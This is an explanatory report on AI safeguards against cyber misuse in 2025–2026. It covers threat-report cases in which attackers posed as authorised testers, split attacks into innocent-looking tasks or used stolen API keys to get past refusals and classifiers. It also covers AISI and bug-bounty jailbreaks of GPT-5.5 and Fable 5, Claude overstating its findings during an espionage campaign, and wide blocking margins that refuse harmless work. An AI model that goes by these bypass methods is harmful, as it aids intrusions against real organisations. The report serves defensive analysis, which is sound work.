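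R² alone can't show what accounts for the other 90% of the variation. Davies and the institute both point mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Davies's comparison of five hours with ten minutes supports this better than the competition data does, because both times come from the same model. Differences in general capability therefore can't explain why one kind of request took about thirty times as long to jailbreak. The institute adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the classifier guarding it is too weak to follow the conversation, a problem Wei and colleagues warned about in 2023.

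### Why biology came before cyber

Companies put more of that effort into biology partly because they expected little offsetting improvement in defenses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reasoned that many more people could then cause such harm, with "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". The policy set no threshold for cyber operations and promised only continuing assessment. It suggested that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary there, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. Anthropic (2026) has since replaced that policy.

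The possible scale of the harm also made companies unwilling to wait for proof. Anthropic turned on the new protections for Claude Opus 4 before it had decided whether the model needed them, and said explicitly that the protections were not aimed at other kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) similarly says that the company should not wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said that detection in biology needed "near perfection" and that human reviewers had to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed, but no published result from 2025 came near that standard.

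Blocking biology requests also disrupts less useful work, because fewer people have a harmless reason to make them. The UK institute suggests that this makes some domains easier to defend. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless requests on its topic. If that topic makes up 0.1% of all traffic, the classifier wrongly blocks one request in 20,000. If it makes up 10%, as security-related code might, the classifier wrongly blocks one in 200.

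OpenAI also faced dual-use requests in biology, and handled them by giving the general public high-level explanations but withholding step-by-step laboratory instructions. This works less well in security because testers often need working code. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that no system can completely prevent cyber misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses".

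Another reason is the length of the work. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that OpenAI's research suggested that making a biological weapon would mean going back to the model with questions over weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice. The experts Anthropic consulted likewise described long processes that often fail. This helps explain why both companies concentrated on universal jailbreaks, but it explains less well why biology came first, since OpenAI later made much the same argument about cyberattacks.

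Timing probably mattered at least as much. Models overtook biologists with doctorates on the UK institute's open-ended questions at the start of 2024. Around then, the best models could complete only about a tenth of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By late 2025 they completed half, and one model had managed some tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience.

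OpenAI also responded to biology risks before cybersecurity risks. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology. Its models' scores on hacking puzzles then rose from 27% in August to 76% in November, and in December it said it would plan for each new model as though it could be highly capable in cybersecurity. So when companies were designing the 2025 classifiers, help with biology seemed the more immediate danger.

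That had changed by February 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was adding probes to detect cyber misuse while Claude was writing its answers, and might block traffic it identified as malicious. Anthropic expected this to cause some friction for legitimate security researchers.

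## Real attackers who used guarded models, 2025 and 2026

Before Anthropic began adding probes for cyber misuse in early 2026, it had disclosed two campaigns in which attackers used Claude to break into organisations. Most public knowledge of such cases comes from threat reports, in which AI developers describe misuse they have detected and stopped.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, to steal data from at least 17 organisations. The criminal then demanded money not to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attacker got in through compromised remote-access connections, and people directed the operation throughout. Claude therefore helped mostly after the break-in, by speeding up work that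 criminals already knew how to do. Its refusals did not stop the attacker, and Anthropic banned the accounts after its investigators found them.

The espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November, relied on the model much more. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

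People chose each target, and several copies of Claude then mapped its systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. In one example, this took Claude one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. People also decided which stolen data to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

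The attackers got past Claude's refusal training by posing as security professionals doing authorised tests and splitting the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that a similar pretext still worked when the security company LayerX tried it in April 2026. Anthropic had not closed the gap some weeks after LayerX reported it. Closing it might also have stopped companies from testing their own networks.

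Account monitoring caught the campaign because the activity went on for so long. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. Anthropic doesn't give a start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers worked before anyone noticed.

The campaign is weak evidence that Claude gave the group new abilities. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available hacking tools, and their own software mostly connected those tools to Claude. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so people had to check them. Claude mainly let the group attack many targets at once with few staff.

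### Automated attacks and stolen keys in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, attackers had Claude carry out or coordinate parts of the attack. The refusals and classifiers evidently failed to stop this, but Anthropic doesn't explain case by case how the attackers got past them. Anthropic's threat intelligence team then found the activity.

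One operation fits public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular focus on military drones. The attacker's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow an attacker down by publishing a new detection rule, but automated rewriting could make that delay very short. The attackers were probably skilled spies already, so the AI mainly made them faster.

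A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search for zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker. One automated process found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network security equipment in a month. The group targeted about 50 organisations and broke into several. One of the students had interned at a security company, so the group had at least some of the skill before using Claude.

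Several attackers bypassed the access layer by stealing API keys, which are passwords that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took keys from companies they had hacked and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another of their intrusions, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours.

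A lone French-speaking hacker with political aims ran a month-long campaign, entirely on stolen keys, against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, in some cases using an exploit developed with Claude for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress.

Stolen keys weaken account review as well as access limits. The account belongs to a real customer, most of its history may be innocent, and a ban cuts off both the thief and the victim. An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times that the company's protections work in layers and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". That answer is fair for a user who talks the model out of a refusal, but less convincing for a thief using a customer's key.

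Russian-speaking criminals also targeted the AI industry. One of them had stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from a single victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The same attacker then tricked an AI company's automated testing system into giving up its keys, and tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but its access limits held against more than a dozen approaches. A separate Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly used a different model. It also stole its customers' Claude logins and sold them to other resellers.

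Anthropic argues that these campaigns would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier, although none depended on an entirely new kind of attack. The argument is strongest for the hacktivist, who also single-handedly built a search engine covering tens of millions of leaked personal records, and for the ShinyHunters affiliates, who often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI. But Anthropic can't observe what the same people would have managed without Claude, so the size of the capability gain (how far a model takes an attacker beyond the tools already available) is its investigators' judgement.

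### What Google and OpenAI reported

Google's Threat Intelligence Group also draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's business that responds to break-ins, so it learns about attacks that used other companies' models. The February edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI in late 2025 to work faster on research, deception and malware.

In a May 2026 report, Google described the first zero-day exploit it had found that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit let someone who already had a user's password skip the second login check, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google was highly confident that AI was involved because the code had a textbook style and an invented severity score. Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini, so the case provides no evidence about Gemini's safeguards. The company's discovery of the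 exploit and its work with the software's maker may have prevented the attack.

Other attackers did use Gemini. A Chinese group, APT27, used it to speed up work on software that probably managed a network for hiding the origin of attacks. PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, sent descriptions of the victim's screen to Gemini, which returned instructions on where to tap. This let the malware adapt to whatever was on the screen, which a fixed script would have struggled to do. Gemini's refusals did not stop it. The security company ESET identified the malware before Google published an analysis and disabled the attacker's assets.

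Google's reports later in the year focused on automation. A criminal group called TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). It worked from inside a victim's cloud account and collected thousands of other organisations' credentials. Google thought the speed was new but not the methods. As of September, Google had still not seen an attacker automate the whole process of discovering a zero-day and using it against a real target, CyberInsider (2026) reported.

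Two months later Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out the first fully automated AI cyberattack, with a system called exploit_agent. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that the tools left obvious traces because they favoured speed over stealth. However, Mancini (2026), in The Hill, reported that Google's analysts placed the threat at a stage where AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google also described systems that study software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack that exploits it. The software's maker already knows about those flaws, so this doesn't contradict what Google said about zero-days in September.

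OpenAI's published cases include fewer serious intrusions. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks involved in scams, propaganda or hacking, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). IT Brew (2025) reported that the company saw no evidence that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities.

Most of the cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are scams and covert influence operations. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts tied to romance and investment fraud in Cambodia and blocked the criminals from registering new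 ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

### The record of account monitoring

The largest public set of detections is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts. Anthropic banned others too, but the researchers chose those with enough detail to classify against MITRE ATT&CK.

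Sixty-seven percent of the attackers had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement (moving from one hacked computer to others on the same network). Guru and colleagues gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100, combining the threat the attacker posed, Claude's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored 100, although its range of techniques was no wider than that of many medium-risk attackers. It stood out because it had Claude link its techniques into a continuous operation.

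An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). This fits Anthropic's view that less skilled people can now do dangerous things, but the researchers estimated both quantities from the same accounts, and the score measures concern rather than damage.

The share of attackers with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Suppose 400 low-risk and 400 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half. If Anthropic caught half of the low-risk group and a quarter of the higher-risk group, 33% of those caught would be higher-risk. If it later caught 64% of the higher-risk group and nothing else changed, the share would be 56%. Detection would have to improve a great deal to explain the whole rise. Some of the rise is therefore probably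 real, but the published figures don't show how much.

Experts interviewed by the New York Times said monitoring has general weaknesses because companies have to follow an enormous amount of activity and are reluctant to ban legitimate customers.

### What outsiders can check

Critics say readers have to take much of this on trust. After Anthropic published its September 2026 report, one user on X complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified", according to The National (2026). This criticism fits the November 2025 report better, because that report names no victims and contains no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and malware signatures, that other defenders could look for in their own systems. Anthropic says it inferred Claude's 80 to 90% share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it didn't publish the data or the calculation.

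The September 2026 report partly addresses the complaint by including indicators for several cases. It also contains samples of malicious code and prompts, as an Associated Press story carried by WDBO noted. Microsoft had separately described the Russian group's method of infecting hotel Wi-Fi users that July, which provides some outside confirmation of that operation. Indicators can help establish that an attack happened, but determining how much of it the model did requires the developer's logs.

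The cases are also a selection, which Anthropic describes as the most notable and novel activity it found rather than typical misuse. They show that attackers got past the safeguards, but they don't show how many others gave up after a refusal or were never caught. Some signs of misuse come from other sources. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks.

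Each developer also sees mainly what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, so one company's records can show a harmless-looking fragment of a larger operation. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer has a record of that use.

This makes it hard to interpret the lack of known cases on Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos up to August 2026, and credits safeguards that greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 had been available for less than three months, and only selected organisations had access to Mythos.

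## How the safeguards for the strongest hacking models worked, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not plan to offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

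Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use it to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic wanted them to get ahead of attackers before similar models spread. Anthropic expected another company to release such a model in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

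### GPT-5.5 and the shrinking head start

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished it in two of ten. On separate expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

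Ten attempts are too few to show that a model with three successes is better than one with two. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the simulation in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Nobody defends the simulated network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that both models could take over a small, badly defended network once inside it, but not that they could do the same to a well-defended one.

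The models differed more at writing exploits. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards taking control of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, starting from a known flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next two models reports that Mythos Preview scored 69% of the available points and GPT-5.5 scored 34%.

OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-5.5 to the public, through ChatGPT and its programming interface, and relied on safeguards to stop misuse. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have been more cautious than necessary, or might have lacked the computing power for a wider release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that some sceptics made a similar point, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. A few weeks without a catastrophe is weak evidence, and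 it could mean either that the model is less dangerous than feared or that its safeguards held.

### Six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card describes much the same layers of safeguards as the later GPT-5.6 had. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added limits on the two kinds of work it thought would help attackers most: large searches for flaws run by agents, and attacks that chain several exploits together. Only users in its vetted access programme could get help with either.

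In OpenAI's tests of refusal training, GPT-5.5 followed the cyber policy in 92.8% of difficult cases drawn from real traffic, down from 96.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. These cases include both legitimate and forbidden requests, so GPT-5.5 may have wrongly refused more often, wrongly helped more often, or both. On cases that OpenAI generated artificially, the score rose from 97.3% to 97.5%.

AISI then tested the whole set of safeguards. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps, which is the form most serious hacking takes.

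OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards in response. It then gave AISI a version with a configuration fault, so AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI's other evidence came from separate campaigns by outside red-teamers. The company says the safeguards, as configured at launch, blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified.

This is a much easier test to pass than AISI's. A developer who knows exactly which attacks to expect can train a classifier to recognise them, so the result reveals little about whether the safeguards would stop a modified attack. OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.5 with a repair for a known failure, but without outside confirmation that the repair would hold against the experts who had found the failure. OpenAI's internal safety group had concluded that the safeguards reduced the risks sufficiently.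 That judgement also rested on account review and vetted access, which AISI's six hours of testing did not measure.

### Practice on weaker models

Anthropic took a slower route, deciding to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models before offering the public a model like Mythos Preview. The first was Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April with classifiers that block prohibited and high-risk requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the company had also experimented during training with ways to limit the model's hacking ability in particular.

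These early safeguards did not stop a persistent attacker. In the internal test described earlier, Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic had started with weaker models so that such failures would matter less.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, whose first members had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that releasing models of this class to the public would require highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". One week later, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough.

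The two statements are hard to reconcile. The safeguards can't have been only a week old, since outsiders had already made about 100,000 attempts on a very similar set by 5 June. Anthropic had also moved staff from other teams in the month before launch, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. The most likely explanation is that the company still did not think it could block attackers precisely, and chose to release the model with safeguards that also blocked a lot of harmless work.

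### One model in two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model at the same price, as its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with the cyber safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing members without them. Under its own risk framework, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of two tiers for cyber, but decided that the model's test results were strong enough to justify extra protection anyway.

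Fable 5 uses the pairing of probe and classifier that Anthropic had developed to guard against biological and chemical weapons, now trained on cyberattacks. Anthropic started with a collection of forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added new attacks from automated red-teaming. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these would make large-scale misuse possible.

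On most of Anthropic's services, when Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice of the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own, weaker cyber safeguards. The safeguards on Fable 5 therefore mainly restrict access to what Fable 5 can do beyond Opus 4.8, and that gap varies a good deal with the task.

| Task | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
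| Write a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defences removed | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Exploit known flaws in V8 (share of points) | 78% | 40% |
| Find a flaw in open-source software and use it to write to the computer's memory, or get further | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

An attacker who gets Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 loses most of the ability to write a Firefox exploit, but very little of the ability to reproduce a known flaw. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no gain in hacking capability over Opus 4.8, but this is true only as long as the classifiers detect hacking requests.

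The safeguards nearly always worked when nobody was trying to evade them. On ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. In some cases the model had probably done a fair amount of preparatory work before it was flagged. The delay makes sense for a system that looks for a pattern of behaviour, but it also suggests why an attacker would try to split a job into short, unremarkable pieces.

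Anthropic also began to keep all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

### What outside testers found

Anthropic's most prominent result was that its bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Nearly all of that effort went into attacking a version of Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. That version had the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on similar data, so the result probably carries over, but the two systems are not identical. The hours are also an estimate. They average about 36 seconds for each of the 100,000 attempts, so many attempts must have been quick variations on earlier ones.

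In a smaller private competition, participants made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded. The competition was so difficult that Anthropic began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested.

Anthropic acknowledges that participants in both competitions could not run highly automated attacks, because they had no access to the programming interface, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. A criminal with an ordinary developer account could do both. Anthropic's automated attacker could also do both, and it completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5.

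Most testers worked from a set of tasks that Anthropic had chosen because Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do them. If a tester failed, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than a lack of ability in the model. The tasks included writing ransomware and breaking into a target system.

AISI had only a short time to test Fable 5's final safeguards before launch. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. They were still working on the jailbreak when the model went on sale.

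AISI warned against comparing those two days with the six hours for GPT-5.5. Its testers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of long task, and the time this took is unrelated to how strong the safeguards are.

Several companies also tested the safeguards, mostly on the modified Opus 4.8:

- Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It spent roughly another five days on a published jailbreaking technique without finding a universal jailbreak.
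- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared, and not just to suspicious words.
- ALICE could not get the model to complete any task, although it found the blocking inconsistent on borderline dual-use requests.

Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single questions, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Yet AISI had got answers to single questions within hours. AISI's testers developed their own attack, whereas the partner used a fixed list that any developer could have prepared for, so AISI's result is the better guide to what a skilled attacker could do.

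Anthropic expected the classifiers to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect, and together the tests support that expectation. Any remaining jailbreaks should then take enough time and effort that Anthropic could notice them before anybody used them widely. Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit roughly fits this description, since it took days of specialist work and the result did not transfer to other tasks.

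Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. The company also argued that talking the model out of its refusals does not switch off the separate classifiers.

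Anthropic's description of the design is fair, and Pliny's screenshots don't seem to have refuted it. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the two sides defined a jailbreak differently. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or other tool that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. Many people in the jailbreaking community would count any answer that the model should have refused as a jailbreak.

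### The four categories of request

The classifiers sort cyber requests into the four categories introduced at the start. Anthropic has published long lists of examples for each category, and a few are included here.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Wiping a victim's data; hiding malware from antivirus software; hijacking internet traffic | Block |
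| High-risk dual use | Trying stolen passwords on many accounts; escaping from a virtual machine; testing the security of bank payment systems | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; researching the dark web; testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Analysing logs after a break-in; configuring firewalls; studying how a piece of malware works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

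The categories depend on how a request's benefit compares with its harm, not on whether the request is criminal. For example, defenders regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network to test their own alarms, but Anthropic prohibits both because they could do great harm and are common in real attacks.

Some of the boundaries are probably hard for a classifier to apply. Working out what a piece of malware does is classed as benign, while fixing a bug in it is prohibited, and both requests may contain the same code. Searches for software flaws are harder still to classify, because their category depends on whether other models could find the same flaws, and the classifier may have to decide before the search has found anything.

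Anthropic blocks the automatic writing of exploits because attackers can sometimes build them from a public report of a flaw or by studying a security update. It does not try to block every search for flaws, because defenders depend on these searches. Security researchers have long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers.

These classifiers don't cover fraud, cheating in games or stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Other classifiers cover some of these uses, and Anthropic doesn't consider every one of them harmful.

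### The safety margin

Anthropic sets a classifier's blocking threshold well below the point where a request is more likely harmful than not, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks because of this. It covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

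The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may lower a request's score only slightly, and with a wide margin, the requests this lets through are mostly ones that were unlikely to do harm. An attacker has to disguise a clearly harmful request much more thoroughly to get it past the same threshold.

Blocking mostly affects ordinary users, because they far outnumber attackers. In an invented example, users send 10 million requests, 1,000 of them malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones would stop 990 malicious requests and 99,990 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its blocks would be correct.

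The general formula is:

share of blocks that are correct = (m × c) / (m × c + (1 − m) × w)

Here m is the share of requests that are malicious, c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and w is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks. When m is tiny, most blocked requests are harmless even if w is small.

Moving the threshold changes both c and w. The next table adds two more invented settings of the same classifier. The high threshold catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. The low threshold catches 99.9% and wrongly blocks 5%.

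| Threshold | Malicious requests stopped | Malicious requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (small margin) | 900 | 100 | 9,999 | 8.3% |
| Middle | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1.0% |
| Low (large margin) | 999 | 1 | 499,950 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle blocks about 1,000 more harmless requests for each extra malicious request it stops, and lowering it from middle to low blocks about 44,000 more for each. Whether the low threshold is worth using depends on how much damage the last few malicious requests could do. One missed request might matter a great deal if the model can write exploits for a major browser, but the low threshold would be hard to defend for a model that mostly repeats what free tools can do.

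Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes a wide safety margin less disruptive. A programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a good model and may hardly notice the difference. But a security researcher who wanted Fable 5 for its skill with exploits can't use that skill when their requests are blocked.

The example also shows why it helps to know something about the user. Suppose Anthropic runs the middle setting only on accounts that have already behaved suspiciously, where 1 request in 10 is malicious. The classifier still catches the same share of malicious requests and wrongly blocks the same share of legitimate ones, but about 92% of its blocks are now correct. Vetted access instead removes legitimate professionals from the group whose requests the classifier screens.

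Anthropic's launch post doesn't give a false-positive rate for the cyber safeguards alone. It reports that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but that figure also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. It is also an average over all users, many of whom never ask about security, so a penetration tester would have triggered the classifiers far more often.

Penn, an Anthropic executive, accepted that the safeguards would initially block some benign requests. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Penn told reporters that the company wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could" and would improve the safeguards after launch. But in late June, after a report by Amazon researchers, Anthropic added a stricter classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

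Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may do some work on vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, so an attacker gains less from a malicious request that slips through.

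## The US export controls on Fable 5, June 2026

On 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had postponed an earlier version out of concern for America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The slimmer version he signed set deadlines for federal agencies but made participation voluntary for AI developers.

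Agencies had 30 days for most of the defensive work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had to issue binding directives on protecting civilian government systems. It also had to help state and local authorities and small operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse, which AI companies could join voluntarily, to coordinate searches for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

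The agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring new models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

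Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as voluntary in form, but noted that it created substantial new machinery and was the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

The 60 days ran until 1 August, so these arrangements did not exist when Anthropic released Fable 5. The order dealt with models' capabilities and set no standard for how well their safeguards should resist jailbreaks. Officials who heard about a jailbreak in June therefore had no agreed way to judge whether it was serious.

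### From Amazon's report to a worldwide suspension

Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past the model's safeguards and told Anthropic. Broadly, the model refused to do some work as a security review but did it when asked for routine code repair.

The government learned of the finding partly by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to the Mythos models. Jassy did so that day, but added that the hacking abilities of all the leading companies' models were a concern.

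On 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everybody.

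Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would effectively take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

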